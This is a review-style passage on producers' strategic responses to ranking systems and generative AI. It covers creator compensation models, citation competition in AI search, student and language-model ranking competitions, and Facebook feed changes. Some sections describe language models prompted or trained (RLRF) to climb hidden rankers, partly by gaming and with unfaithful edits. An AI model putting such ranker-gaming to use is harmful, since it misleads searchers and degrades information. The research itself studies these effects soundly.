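*Content Prompting* doesn't report a trial with real producers, and its method for planning prompts to many producers at once is far from practical. With ten producers, 100 users and 50 kinds of content, a leading commercial solver failed to find any workable plan in 12 hours.

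## Models of producers who use generative AI

Most models so far assume that better content costs more to make and that users see the producers' own items. Generative AI weakens both assumptions. A creator can generate a picture or an article at almost no cost. In generative search, an AI answers users directly, so a publisher may supply the information without getting a visit.

### When content costs nothing to make

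*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models creators who each make one item, either manually or with AI. Manual work has a cost and produces the kind of content the creator likes. AI is free, but the creator gets a random draw from what the AI model tends to produce. The platform can't tell which items were made with AI. Creators' tastes have the same distribution as users' tastes, so if every creator worked manually, the content would match demand.

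Suppose 100 creators serve 100 users, and half of each group like mainstream pictures and half like unusual ones. In Chaimanowong's examples, the revenue from each kind of picture is the square root of the product of two numbers: how many users want that kind and how many pictures of it there are. Fifty pictures of each kind would bring in 100 in total, or 1 per picture. The platform keeps 85%, which leaves the creator 0.15 per picture, and making a picture by hand also costs 0.15. Assume that creators who break even still take part. The AI model makes a mainstream picture 90% of the time.

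If everyone used AI, 90 mainstream pictures would earn their creators 0.11 each and 10 unusual ones would earn 0.34 each. A creator with unusual tastes could then make a profit of 0.19 by working manually, compared with an average of 0.13 from AI. Some of these creators therefore return to manual work, until there are enough unusual pictures that the two methods are equally profitable. At that point there are only 14 unusual pictures for the 50 users who want them.

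The mix of pictures can match demand only if the AI model's output already does. If the mix matched demand, every picture would earn the same amount, so nobody would have a reason to pay for manual work. Everyone would use AI, and the mix would become whatever the AI model produces.

A better AI model can end manual work. If 20% of its pictures were unusual, no creator could profit from making pictures by hand. Users would still be better off, with 20 unusual pictures instead of 14.

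### Paying for scarce content

Chaimanowong proposes a fixed payment for every item whose revenue passes a threshold. An item earns more when few others compete for the same users, so high revenue is a sign of scarcity. The platform doesn't need to detect AI use or know in advance what users want.

The table applies Chaimanowong's formulas to the 100 creators. In the third row, the payment goes to pictures that earn their creator at least 0.20. In the last row, the threshold is just above 0.15.

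| | Creators working manually | Unusual pictures | Total revenue | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 50 | 100 | 85.0 |
| AI, no payment | 5 | 14 | 92 | 78.3 |
| AI, payment of 0.09 | 20 | 28 | 97 | 80.2 |
| AI, payment of almost 0.17 | 44 | Almost 50 | Almost 100 | 76.7 |

A payment of 0.09 roughly maximizes the platform's profit, but it closes less than half of the gap in unusual pictures. About 8 of the 28 qualifying pictures come from AI, and the platform has to pay for those too. The platform could bring the mix as close to demand as it liked, but the cost would leave it worse off than paying nothing.

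The case for the payment also depends heavily on the platform's commission. Chaimanowong's numerical examples use 85% and 90%, although the paper gives 30% to 45% as typical of large platforms. If the platform in the example kept 45% and manual work still cost 0.15, there would be 36 unusual pictures without a threshold payment, and by the same formulas any such payment would cost the platform more than it brought in. A lower commission would increase variety more than the threshold payment does, though the platform would earn much less. The proof that no other payment rule would be more profitable requires a commission of at most two-thirds in this case, so it doesn't cover the paper's own examples.

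All of this treats the AI model as fixed, but Chaimanowong also simulates ten rounds in which each new AI model learns from the previous round's content. Users' tastes form two clusters, and without a payment the content gradually collects between them, where few users want it. This is a form of model collapse, in which AI models deteriorate as they train on the output of earlier ones. The best of the payments tested raised the platform's total profit over the ten rounds by about 8%. In a separate one-round simulation with a poorly trained AI model, the best payment raised profit by only 3%.

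The random draw is a strong assumption, because creators who could easily direct an AI model towards unusual pictures would fill the gap themselves. Chaimanowong answers that the model describes variation within a single request, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, and that steering the result further takes effort. That effort shrinks as AI models get better at following instructions. The model also assumes that manual and AI content are equally good, so it can't show whether the payment would improve quality.

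Adding AI models doesn't necessarily restore variety. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026), platforms choose which AI model to offer their users. In one example, two platforms offer different AI models, each better for one of two groups of users. When a third AI model becomes available, both platforms switch to it, and average user welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84.

### Rivals that learn from human work

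An AI model trained on human work may depend on the people it competes with. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models this dependence by making the amount of competitive content from AI grow with the total amount that people make. Human creators and AI then divide the audience in proportion to their content, measured as a single number that combines quantity and quality.

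Suppose two creators compete for an audience worth 100, and each unit of content costs 1. Without AI, each makes 25 units, wins half the audience and earns a profit of 25. Now suppose AI can make as much content as the two creators combined. It takes half the audience, which leaves the creators competing for 50. Each makes 12.5 units and earns a profit of 12.5. Total output is still 50 units, but AI now makes half of it.

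Human work shrinks in this example but doesn't disappear. Yao and colleagues prove that the competition has exactly one equilibrium in which no creator randomises, if extra human content raises AI's output by at least as large a percentage as it raises the audience. They also study a version in which any creator can switch to AI at no cost. Overall, they conclude that people and AI can coexist stably.

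*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, human content creation eventually stops on every topic, and a creator's best strategy involves delaying that moment while earning as much as possible beforehand. Whether human creators can coexist with AI may depend on how quickly AI loses what it has learned. In Yao and colleagues' model, AI gets worse as soon as people create less, which protects the remaining creators. They would not have that protection if the AI kept what it had already learned.

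Creators can also benefit from each other's work through the AI tools they use. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) shows that this can undermine the usual ways of dividing exposure. In one example, each creator chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and full effort reduces a creator's payoff by 0.25. The quality of the first creator's content is half their effort. The quality of the second creator's content is the product of the two creators' efforts, as if an AI tool were helping rework the first creator's material.

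If the platform divides exposure in proportion to quality, extra work by the first creator raises both qualities by the same percentage and leaves the shares unchanged. The first creator therefore keeps cutting back. If the first creator stops completely, the second has nothing to rework and stops too. But then the first creator could win all the exposure with a tiny effort, which would bring the second creator back. So no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium. Ohayon and colleagues give another example in which no such equilibrium exists when the platform gives all the exposure to the best item.

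One proposed rule gives each creator a maximum share of exposure and multiplies it by the quality of that creator's work, so a rival's success can't reduce anyone's exposure. If the maximum shares are 60% and 40%, both creators make a full effort. Their qualities are 0.5 and 1, so they receive 30% and 40% of the exposure, and the platform fills the remaining 30% with something else. Like the Shapley mediator, this rule gives up some exposure to get a stable outcome.

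The shares have to reflect which creators support which others. If the platform chose one-third and two-thirds, matching the two qualities at full effort, the first creator would earn at most 0.17 for work that costs 0.25 and would quit. The second creator's quality would then fall to zero. Ohayon and colleagues prove that their rule always has an equilibrium that is at least as good as any other for every creator and for total quality. However, finding the best shares is NP-hard, and the platform needs to know how much each creator's work helps the others. The proof also assumes that other people's work never makes a creator's own effort less productive. That assumption would fail if AI could reproduce a good article so well that writing another one added little.

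### When the answer replaces the page

AI answers can also take readers away from the producers whose work they draw on. In a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reduced clicks to ordinary results by 39.8%. Liu and Zhu (2026) cite this experiment in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* and ask how producers would respond.

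In one model, a producer divides limited space between information that everyone values and information for a particular audience. A phone review site, for example, could test battery life or explain which camera settings suit wildlife photographers. The site charges readers, who can use AI instead. An unreliable AI has no effect. A moderately reliable one forces producers to cut prices, although no readers leave. Once AI is reliable enough to attract readers, producers shift towards specialised information.

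The first readers to leave are those whose interests don't quite match the site's. The site ran battery tests partly to attract them, so the tests become less worthwhile once those readers prefer AI. In Liu and Zhu's model, the result is more specialised content, which they call polarisation, though it needn't be politically extreme. The effect grows as AI becomes more reliable and is weaker when there are more producers.

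The basic version takes the AI's reliability as given. In an extension, the AI improves when producers publish more broadly useful information, which gives them a second reason to withhold that information, because a weaker AI lets them charge higher prices. They may withhold it even before any readers leave. This reason disappears if the AI model is fixed, and it would probably be weaker for a small site whose pages barely affect the AI's answers.

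### Competing for citations

Publishers can instead try to get AI answers to cite them. In *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) represent each page, question and answer as a point in space. A publisher's utility is its share of citations minus a penalty proportional to the distance between its current page and its original text.

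Suppose an edit moves a page a squared distance of 0.3 from the original, and the cost factor is 0.5. The edit costs 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If it raises the publisher's share of citations from 0.40 to 0.60, the net gain is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. Because the model squares distance, a move half as long would cost a quarter as much, 0.0375. If the smaller edit brought half of the extra citations, the net gain would be 0.10 − 0.0375 = 0.0625, and the publisher would prefer it.

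Dekel and colleagues model the AI's answer as a weighted average of the pages the AI uses and the platform's own estimate of what the user needs. Pages closer to the answer get more citations. Each edit a publisher makes also moves the answer that publishers are trying to match, whereas in ordinary search they compete to match a fixed query.

With winner-takes-all citation, the page closest to the answer gets all the credit. In one of the paper's examples, three publishers each have an original text at 0.5 on a line, the cost factor is 1, and the answer is the average of their three pages. If the pages start at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, a publisher can put the answer exactly on its own page by moving to the midpoint between its two rivals.

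| Last to move | Publisher 1 | Publisher 2 | Publisher 3 | Answer | Page cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Publisher 2 |
| Publisher 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Publisher 1 |
| Publisher 2 | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.70 | 0.675 | Publisher 2 |
| Publisher 3 | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.6625 | 0.6625 | Publisher 3 |

The publishers can repeat these moves forever. The pages become almost identical, but each move still wins the entire citation share at a cost of less than 0.04. The game has an equilibrium, in which all three keep their original texts, but these moves never reach it. Dekel and colleagues construct other games that have no equilibrium in which each publisher keeps one page.

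A linear rule gives each publisher an equal share, adjusted by how much closer its page is to the answer than its rivals' pages are on average. Under this rule, publisher 1's first move would raise its share only from 33.2% to 33.4%, which isn't worth the cost of 0.0225. Dekel and colleagues prove that publishers under the linear rule will always eventually stop editing if they ignore negligible gains and the answer uses every publisher's page. As with backward rewarding, each profitable edit raises a single quantity that has a maximum, so the edits can't continue forever.

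The guarantee doesn't hold if the answer uses only some of the pages, as it does in most generative search. A softmax rule, under which citation shares fall smoothly with distance, has no guarantee in either case. In simulations with five publishers, the publishers always settled under the linear and softmax rules when the answer used all the pages, but almost never settled within 1,000 rounds under winner-takes-all.

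### Stable pages can be less useful

A platform could make its system perfectly stable by giving every publisher the same share of citations regardless of what they wrote. Publishers would then gain no citations by editing, so even pages that answered the question badly would stay unchanged.

Dekel and colleagues measure users' welfare by the answer's relevance to the question and the cited pages' relevance to the answer. When the answer drew on all the pages and also on the platform's own estimate, winner-takes-all did better on both measures than the smoother rules. Publishers who edited their pages to be closer to the answer also moved closer to the question, but they made larger edits, which lowered their own welfare. When the answer came only from the publishers' pages, winner-takes-all made it less relevant. This may be because publishers then move regardless of the question, as in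 the three-publisher example, where they go from 0.5 to about 0.67.

Using more pages made the linear and softmax rules more stable but generally made answers less relevant, because the extra pages were further from the question. The best rule therefore depends on how much the platform cares about publishers' costs, the answer and the citations.

These comparisons rely on simulations in two dimensions, while the vectors that represent real text usually have hundreds. The differences in welfare between winner-takes-all and the smoother rules shrank as Dekel and colleagues added dimensions. The penalty for an edit depends only on how far it moves the page from the original, so the model can't distinguish investment in quality from gaming. A correction and a misleading phrase incur the same penalty if they move the page equally far.

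The assumption that text is a point matters most for the linear rule's guarantee, which depends on squared distances and on the answer being an exact average. A real answer might take a date from one page and an explanation from another, and no page could be halfway between them. The instability of winner-takes-all probably depends less on the geometry, because any rule that lets a small edit win every citation gives the losing publishers a reason to keep editing. To see how they would edit, researchers have to use real documents instead of points, as they do in controlled ranking competitions.

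## Controlled ranking competitions between students and between language models

In a controlled ranking competition, a few authors rewrite short documents to climb a ranking whose rule they don't know. They compete for one search query and usually start from the same document. In each round, a ranker orders their documents. The authors see the ranking and each other's text, then revise and resubmit their own documents. The experimenter knows the rule and keeps every draft, so it is much easier to tell which edits respond to the ranking than it is on the live web.

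### Students who copied the winner

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues ran the first of these competitions with 52 students on an information retrieval course (*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, 2017). It lasted eight rounds and covered 31 queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Five students competed for nearly every query, and each student worked on three queries. Documents could be up to 150 words long. The ranker, LambdaMART, combined 25 features of the text, including how many of the query's words it contained.

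Students earned extra exam credit. At first, the winner got two-thirds of a point and everyone else got one-third. Many students hardly changed their documents under this scheme. From the fifth round, the top three got one point, two-thirds and one-third respectively, and the rest got nothing.

Students who lost made their documents gradually more like the winner's. Raifer and colleagues tracked documents that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. Some started above the winners on a given feature, such as the proportion of very common words, and others started below, but both moved towards the winners' level. When the winner changed, a statistical model with no knowledge of the ranker identified the new winner about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random pick. The model used only each document's similarity to the previous winner and the changes in its words.

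Copying makes sense for an author who knows only the past rankings. Suppose documents lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to how often they use the query's words, and the score rises to a single peak and then falls. If a document at 0.3 loses to one at 0.6, the peak must be above 0.3, because otherwise scores would fall from 0.3 onwards and the first document would have won. The losing author should therefore move up, towards the winner. If larger edits take slightly more effort, the losing author's safest choice is the nearest point that could still be the peak, and the winner has no reason to move.

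When every author follows this strategy, the result is the minimax regret equilibrium described earlier. Raifer and colleagues' proof assumes a single peak, which the competition's ranker didn't have. It shows that copying is reasonable for an author who doesn't know the ranking rule, but an author who knew it might do something quite different.

Economists have studied similar behaviour as herding. In their standard models, the first few people choose with poor information, and later people copy them and ignore their own information, so a whole group can settle on a bad option. Authors in a ranking competition have a better reason to copy, because first place is evidence about the ranker. The effect of herding on readers depends on the first-placed document.

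The share of relevant documents fell over the eight rounds. Raifer and colleagues see this as a harmful effect of optimising for search. But from the second round, the ranker also favoured documents that differed from the relevant example every student had received, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material. The decline is therefore better evidence that authors follow a ranking rule than that competition itself makes documents less relevant. Keyword stuffing, the unnatural repetition of query words, fell until the fifth round and rose again after the prizes for high rankings increased.

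### Planting a document in first place

If authors copy whatever ranks first, someone who controls first place can influence what everyone writes. *Driving the Herd* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 100 students in 240 competitions of five rounds each. Students earned bonuses to their course grades, and documents again had a limit of 150 words. Two students took part in each competition. The other authors they saw were replays of students from the 2017 competition, but the two students weren't told this.

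Thirty control competitions used an ordinary ranker. In another 150, the researchers wrote a document with a particular property and placed it first in every round, whatever its score. They wanted to see whether students would shift towards one part of a topic, write irrelevant text, write less, or stop using the query's words. For the query "barbados", for example, users wanted to know about the island's history.

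| Intended effect | Document placed first | Students' response |
|---|---|---|
| Drift to one sub-topic | Covers only the flag, or only tourist activities | Documents became much more similar to the planted one than to one on the other sub-topic |
| Irrelevant text | Mentions Barbados but is about pirates | Far fewer annotators judged the documents relevant by the end |
| Shorter documents | About 30 words on average, compared with 133 in the starting examples | Length fell sharply for four rounds, then rose slightly |
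| Fewer query words | Calls the island "Bimshire" | Use of query words fell for the first few rounds, then partly recovered |

All four effects were statistically significant compared with the control competitions. Goren and colleagues plot the effects round by round but give no summary figures for their size. Students seem to have followed the example's length quite closely. Those who saw the planted irrelevant documents, which averaged 119 words, shortened their work a little more than the control group, but much less than students who saw a 30-word winner.

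The result for query words is the most surprising, because the students knew that search engines generally reward them. The hidden ranker also rewarded them, and students in the control competitions used more of them over time. Students who followed the planted example and used fewer were probably hurting their own ranking, which may be why they restored some of the words in the last round or two. Authors may abandon a misleading example once copying it stops helping their ranking, and five rounds are too few to tell whether the other effects would also have faded.

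In the remaining 60 competitions, Goren and colleagues biased the ranker towards one sub-topic instead of planting a document. The ranker scored each document by how closely its vocabulary matched that of five sample documents the students never saw. This moved students' vocabulary towards the sub-topic more than planting a document did. But according to human annotators' judgments, students' work became significantly more relevant to the chosen sub-topic than to the other one only when a document was planted. With the biased ranker, students may have picked up the right words without saying much more about the subject, which would be closer to gaming than to quality investment.

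However, planting did more harm to the topic as a whole. With planting, the documents' relevance to the original question fell substantially by the third round and only partly recovered, whereas with the biased ranker it ended almost where it began.

A search engine has no obvious reason to plant documents. Goren and colleagues are more concerned about accidental biases, such as a scoring method that favours short pages, and about publishers who get a carefully designed page ranked first so that others will imitate it.

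One possible remedy is to make the ranker reward variety. In *Search results diversification in competitive search*, Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) studied rankers that consider both the relevance of results and how much they differ from one another. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* analyzes this approach using game theory.

### Language models against students

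Automated authors entered these competitions before modern language models did. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) entered a program in live contests against experienced students. The program replaced one sentence at a time to try to raise a document's rank without damaging the text.

In *Automatic Document Editing for Improved Ranking*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to edit a document to improve its ranking while keeping the text very similar to the original and within 150 words. They tried 192 ways of showing it past rankings. The most effective prompts showed pairs of documents with the higher-ranked one marked, or whole ranked lists. Prompts that showed only past winners worked worst. Losing documents evidently help to show which of a winner's features matter.

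Bardas and colleagues measured success by scaled promotion, the number of places a document rises divided by the largest move it could have made. A document that goes from fourth to second scores 2/3. They first inserted the model's edits into old student competitions, where the best two prompts scored between 0.24 and 0.35 and the students around −0.1. This test favored the model because the students couldn't respond to its edits, and because it edited only lower-ranked documents and so never had to defend first place.

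They then ran live competitions on 15 queries, without telling the students that one of their opponents was a bot. The ranker was E5, a neural model that turns the query and each document into vectors and compares their directions. The results below are averages over the last three of seven rounds.

| | Scaled promotion | Relevant documents | Documents of valid quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot shown pairs | 0.10 | 80% | 82% |
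| Its student opponents | 0.03 | 64% | 93% |
| Bot shown full lists | 0.05 | 80% | 91% |
| Its student opponents | −0.01 | 66% | 73% |

The bots' advantage in rank was much smaller than in the offline test, and only the first bot's was statistically significant. Their documents were more often relevant, but the results for quality conflicted. The two groups of students differed from each other by 20 percentage points on quality, which suggests the samples were too small to compare quality reliably.

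### When every author is a language model

Student competitions are slow, and testing another ranker requires recruiting students again. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator in which every author is a language model. They ran 30 rounds for each of 30 queries, using small models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The authors in each competition were all copies of one model with different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

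Mordo and colleagues compared the results with the student data from the diversification study, in which four students competed for each query over seven rounds. They conclude that language models copy winners more than students do. The models' documents were more alike, but the students' winning documents converged faster, and the difference in outright copying was small. After seven rounds, an average of 3.8 of the four student documents were unique, compared with 3.6 or 3.75 for Meta's Llama 3.1. Copies of one model would probably write similar text even without winners to imitate, so the comparison can't show how much of the similarity comes from herding.

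Annotators rated the models' top-ranked documents higher for quality (2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, compared with about 2.1 for the students' documents) but slightly lower for relevance. The models were also more evenly matched. The most successful model in each contest won about 35% of the rounds, compared with about 65% for the most successful student.

The choice of model had a large effect. With Gemma 2, a Google model, only about half of the five documents in each contest were still unique by the end. When the researchers told Llama not to copy, more documents stayed unique, but in most rounds the top-ranked ones were less relevant and of lower quality. A ban on copying can therefore make the top results worse if the winner really is the best document available.

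Changing the ranker made almost no difference to how similar the documents became when Mordo and colleagues compared E5 with Contriever, another neural ranker, and BM25, a formula based on matching words. *Driving the Herd* found that a biased ranker changed what students wrote, but the two results may be compatible. All three of the simulator's rankers reward closeness to the query, and the study mostly measured how alike the documents were, so it could miss differences in content between rankers that led to the same amount of copying.

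### Training a model on the ranker's choices

In *RLRF* (reinforcement learning from ranker feedback), Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) train a model to write documents that a ranker will place highly, rather than prompting it with past rankings, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The training requires only the order of the documents, not the ranker's scores.

For each of 450 training queries, they keep the document the ranker put first and the one it put last. They then apply a weighted version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse texts. A language model gives every possible text a probability, and DPO raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one. The standard version minimises this quantity for each pair:

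−log σ(β[log(*p*₁/*q*₁) − log(*p*₂/*q*₂)])

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the first- and last-ranked documents, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities the original model gives them. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Mordo and colleagues set at 0.1, determines how strongly a change in probability counts. Before training, the two models are identical, so the quantity is 0.69. If training makes the first-ranked document 20 times as likely as before and the last-ranked one a twentieth as likely, the quantity falls to 0.44.

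The researchers produced the pairs in two ways. In the static method, the model wrote a document and five independent revisions of it, and the ranker ordered the versions. In the dynamic method, five copies of the model competed with one another, so the pairs reflected what the other copies wrote as well as what the ranker placed highly.

Each trained model then competed against four untrained ones for 30 rounds on each of 50 new queries. A model no better than its rivals would win 20% of the time. The table shows win rates with E5 as the ranker and prompts that contained full ranked lists.

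| Model | Training data | Against other kinds of model | Against untrained copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Static | 29% | 58% |
| Mistral | Dynamic | 60% | 75% |
| Gemma | Dynamic | 34% | 54% |
| Llama | Dynamic | 24% | 59% |
| Qwen | Dynamic | 33% | 49% |

Mistral had been the weakest of the four before training. Dynamic training also gave it a more lasting advantage than static training did. Against other kinds of model, the statically trained version won 50% of first rounds but only 22% of final rounds, while the dynamically trained version went from 68% to 66%. Learning what ranks well seems to help at first, until rivals catch up by copying.

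Training on one ranker partly helped a model with others. After training on E5, Mistral won 27% to 29% of the time with three unfamiliar rankers, including a different version of E5, and its lead wasn't significant on one of the three. After training on Contriever, it won 44% to 58% of the time with three unfamiliar rankers. Hiding or replacing a ranker may therefore offer limited protection against gaming. However, the evidence comes from one kind of model and doesn't explain why training on Contriever worked better.

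The trained model's documents were at least as relevant as the untrained model's. In the first round, an average of 2.73 of three annotators judged the trained model's documents relevant, compared with 1.83 for the untrained model's. Each contest had started from a document that all three annotators considered relevant, so the untrained model's first edits seem to have made it less relevant. The gap had narrowed by round 30, mainly because the untrained model improved. Competition seems to have raised relevance here, unlike in the 2017 student competition, where the ranker penalised similarity to a relevant example.

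Accuracy is more of a concern. Mordo and colleagues also tested edits to old student documents and measured how much of the new text the original supported. The trained Mistral scored 0.41, slightly above the untrained version's 0.35 but far below the students' 0.79. A larger Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.94 without special training and gained slightly more in rank than the trained Mistral. Poor faithfulness may therefore be mostly a weakness of small models.

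When only one of the five authors used the dynamically trained model, it made bigger edits than its rivals and kept the set of documents more varied. As more authors used it, the documents generally became more alike, but their ranking scores didn't change significantly. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) cites work by Puerto and colleagues on a similar problem with AI answer engines, where the gains from rewriting a page shrink when competing pages use the same strategies.

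### Twenty rounds with newer models

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) used newer models in separate roles. A Gemini model ranked documents, a GPT model rewrote them, and a Claude model judged their quality. The documents came from six domains, including shopping, news and web pages.

Gao and colleagues built imitation into their simulation and studied its consequences. In each of 20 rounds, a statistical model picked the five features, out of 25, that best distinguished the top-ranked documents. These features included length, readability and the density of statistics. About 29% of the other documents were then rewritten to bring them closer to the top-ranked documents' average on those features, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged.

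In all six domains, resembling the winners became a weaker sign of quality. The correlation between resemblance and quality fell by 0.07 on average, and from 0.20 to 0.10 for web pages. Gao and colleagues also ran a version in which documents were rewritten towards randomly chosen features. In the three domains where they tried this, the correlation barely changed or fell by much less, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop.

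This is a mild case of Goodhart's law. The correlations were weak to begin with, and the documents' average quality generally didn't fall. It hardly changed in several domains and rose in shopping. The documents also didn't become much more alike, perhaps because the rewriting model aimed for numerical targets instead of imitating the winning text.

More capable models may also be less inclined to follow a crowd. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied AI agents that could see what other agents recommended. It compared them with people in Music Lab, an earlier experiment where participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. The agents' recommendations departed from their independent judgement about nine times as far as people's choices did when social influence was weak, and about four times as far when it was strong. However,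 models that did not reason step by step before answering departed 2.4 to 3.2 times as far as those that did. The agents and people had different tasks, and neither group wrote documents. Still, the small models in *CSP* and *RLRF* were not reasoning models, so those competitions may overstate how much current reasoning models would copy.

### Five authors, one query and no readers

The design of these competitions probably makes copying more attractive than it is elsewhere. Authors limited to 150 words have little room to improve quality through original reporting or testing, but they can borrow from the winner in a few minutes. They also can't leave or choose another subject. A student who keeps losing on "used car parts" has to keep writing about them, whereas the producer in the earlier three-producer example could abandon topic B.

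*Competitive Retrieval* relaxes one of these limits by asking students to rank well for several queries that express the same need, though everyone still writes about the same topic. It also proves that authors who keep making their best available edit may never reach an equilibrium, even when one exists.

The competitions also have no readers whose behaviour affects the ranking. The rankers mostly use the text alone, so an author can't gain from a loyal audience, a good reputation or a headline that attracts clicks. Annotators' relevance scores for individual documents also don't capture that five nearly identical relevant documents may be less useful to readers than five different ones.

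Exam credit is a weak substitute for a publisher's income, and the 2017 students behaved differently when the prizes changed. Publishers have more at stake, so they may try harder to find out what a platform rewards, but their staff, costs and existing audiences make it harder to change what they produce. Newspapers had to decide whether to make such changes when Facebook changed its feed.

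## How newspapers changed when Facebook changed its feed

Large newspapers employ people to adapt stories to platforms. The New York Times appointed its first social media editor in 2009, and *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) describes how other newsrooms hired similar staff over the following decade. These editors had many changes at Facebook to adapt to. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz et al., 2025) lists 399 policy announcements by Facebook and its parent company, Meta, between 2016 and 2025. The table shows the feed changes that mattered most for news, including two from before 2016.

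| Date | Change to the feed |
|---|---|
| December 2013 and August 2014 | More exposure for quality news from publishers |
| June 2016 | More weight for the activity of friends and family |
| December 2017 | Less exposure for engagement bait |
| January 2018 | More posts from friends and family, leaving less room for publishers |
| February 2021 | First tests of showing less political content |
| July 2022 | Less political content for users worldwide |
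| April 2023 | Further limits, such as not showing several political posts in a row |
| January 2025 | End of the limits on political content |

Engagement bait means posts that goad people into reacting, for example by asking them to vote with a like. It is a form of gaming, so the 2017 change should have made gaming less rewarding. The 2018 and 2022 changes instead reduced the exposure many publishers could expect, whatever they did.

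### Separating the feed from the news

Comparing newspapers before and after a feed change can't isolate the feed's effect, because the news changes too. An election fills newspapers with politics whatever Facebook does. Researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare how much the newspapers changed with how much a control changed, where the control is something similar that the new feed shouldn't affect.

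Suppose a newspaper posts 100 political stories a month on Facebook before a feed change and 156 afterwards, while the number in its print edition rises from 200 to 240. Print coverage has grown by 20%, so the newspaper would probably have posted about 120 stories on Facebook without the feed change. It posted 156, which is 30% more.

The calculation assumes that both numbers would have grown by the same percentage without the feed change. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Berger showing that online headlines are more negative and emotional than print ones. That difference would distort the estimate only if it was already growing or shrinking.

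A bigger problem is any other change that affects only Facebook posts or only print, such as the newspaper hiring a social media editor in the same month. The feed change can also affect print, which serves as the control. If political stories do well on Facebook, editors may commission more of them for print too. Part of the 20% growth in print would then be an effect of the feed change, and the 30% would underestimate the full effect.

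### More politics from German newspapers

Facebook updated its feed in December 2013 and August 2014 to show users more quality news and fewer posts with little information. Using German newspapers' print editions as the control, Garz and Szucs found in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (2023) that the newspapers responded by posting about 30% more stories on substantive political issues.

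The extra coverage was politically balanced, except that newspapers gave a disproportionate share to the Left Party, which they had under-represented on Facebook. As a result, each newspaper's posts became less concentrated on a few political viewpoints, by about half a standard deviation on the indices Garz and Szucs used.

This is evidence that a ranking rule can increase the supply of serious news as well as clickbait. But a newspaper can post more politics on Facebook by choosing different stories from those it has already written. The print comparison is designed to measure this kind of change, and it would not detect extra reporting that appeared equally in print and on Facebook. The result also concerns the number and variety of political stories, not their quality.

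Print is a good control for the news agenda but a weaker one for newspapers' growing interest in social media. If German newspapers were taking Facebook more seriously in 2013 and 2014 for reasons other than the feed change, print wouldn't show it, and the estimated effect of the feed change would include some of that shift.

### Headlines after the 2022 announcement

On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to reduce political content in users' feeds. Shen matched the print and online headlines of the same stories in eleven large US newspapers, and linked them to the newspapers' Facebook posts, to see whether editors changed how they presented political news.

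To measure slant, Shen used the Congressional Record to identify which phrases Democrats and Republicans each use more often. A headline's score is positive if it has mostly Republican phrases and negative if it has mostly Democratic ones. For example, the New York Times published a story online as "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", which scores −7.17. The print headline referred to "Dismantling the Care Act" and scores 0. Most readers would probably not see much political difference between these headlines.

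Of about 406,000 headline pairs whose print and online wording differed, 89% scored 0 in both versions, meaning the measure detected nothing in either. The scores differed in about 10% of pairs, and the online headline was further left in 57% of those.

Shen's main test covers 3,202 Facebook posts from the three weeks before and after the announcement. Shen compares stories with more and less slanted print headlines, assuming that the more slanted ones are more political and so more exposed to the change. The table shows how strongly each outcome was related to the print headline.

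| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in slant between post and print, per point of print slant in either direction | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Slant of the post, per point of print slant | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Gap in sentiment between post and print, per point of print sentiment in either direction | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Shen's main result, in the first row, is that posts about slanted stories moved closer to the print version after the announcement. The change in sentiment (how positive or negative the wording was) was not statistically significant.

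In the second row, a post carried on average about a third of its print headline's slant before the announcement and nearly two-thirds afterwards. This suggests that Facebook posts about stories with a slanted print headline came closer to print by becoming more slanted, at least relative to posts about other stories. Shen concludes instead that newspapers moderated their framing. The test can't show whether newspapers' posts as a whole became more or less partisan, because it removes any change that affected all stories on the same day.

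A simpler explanation, which Shen also gives, is that editors had less reason to rewrite headlines for Facebook once political posts would reach fewer people. Capozza and colleagues describe a similar response in Russia, where a law made news aggregators less likely to feature independent outlets. Those outlets then wrote longer articles with longer titles, which were less suited to the aggregators' algorithms.

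Several checks suggest that the ranking change was responsible. Average views per post fell by 27% after the announcement. Comments and shares per view hardly changed, so users seem to have been as interested as before in the posts they saw. Newspapers also posted about as often as before. Shen repeated the test on randomly chosen dates and found no significant effect for any of them.

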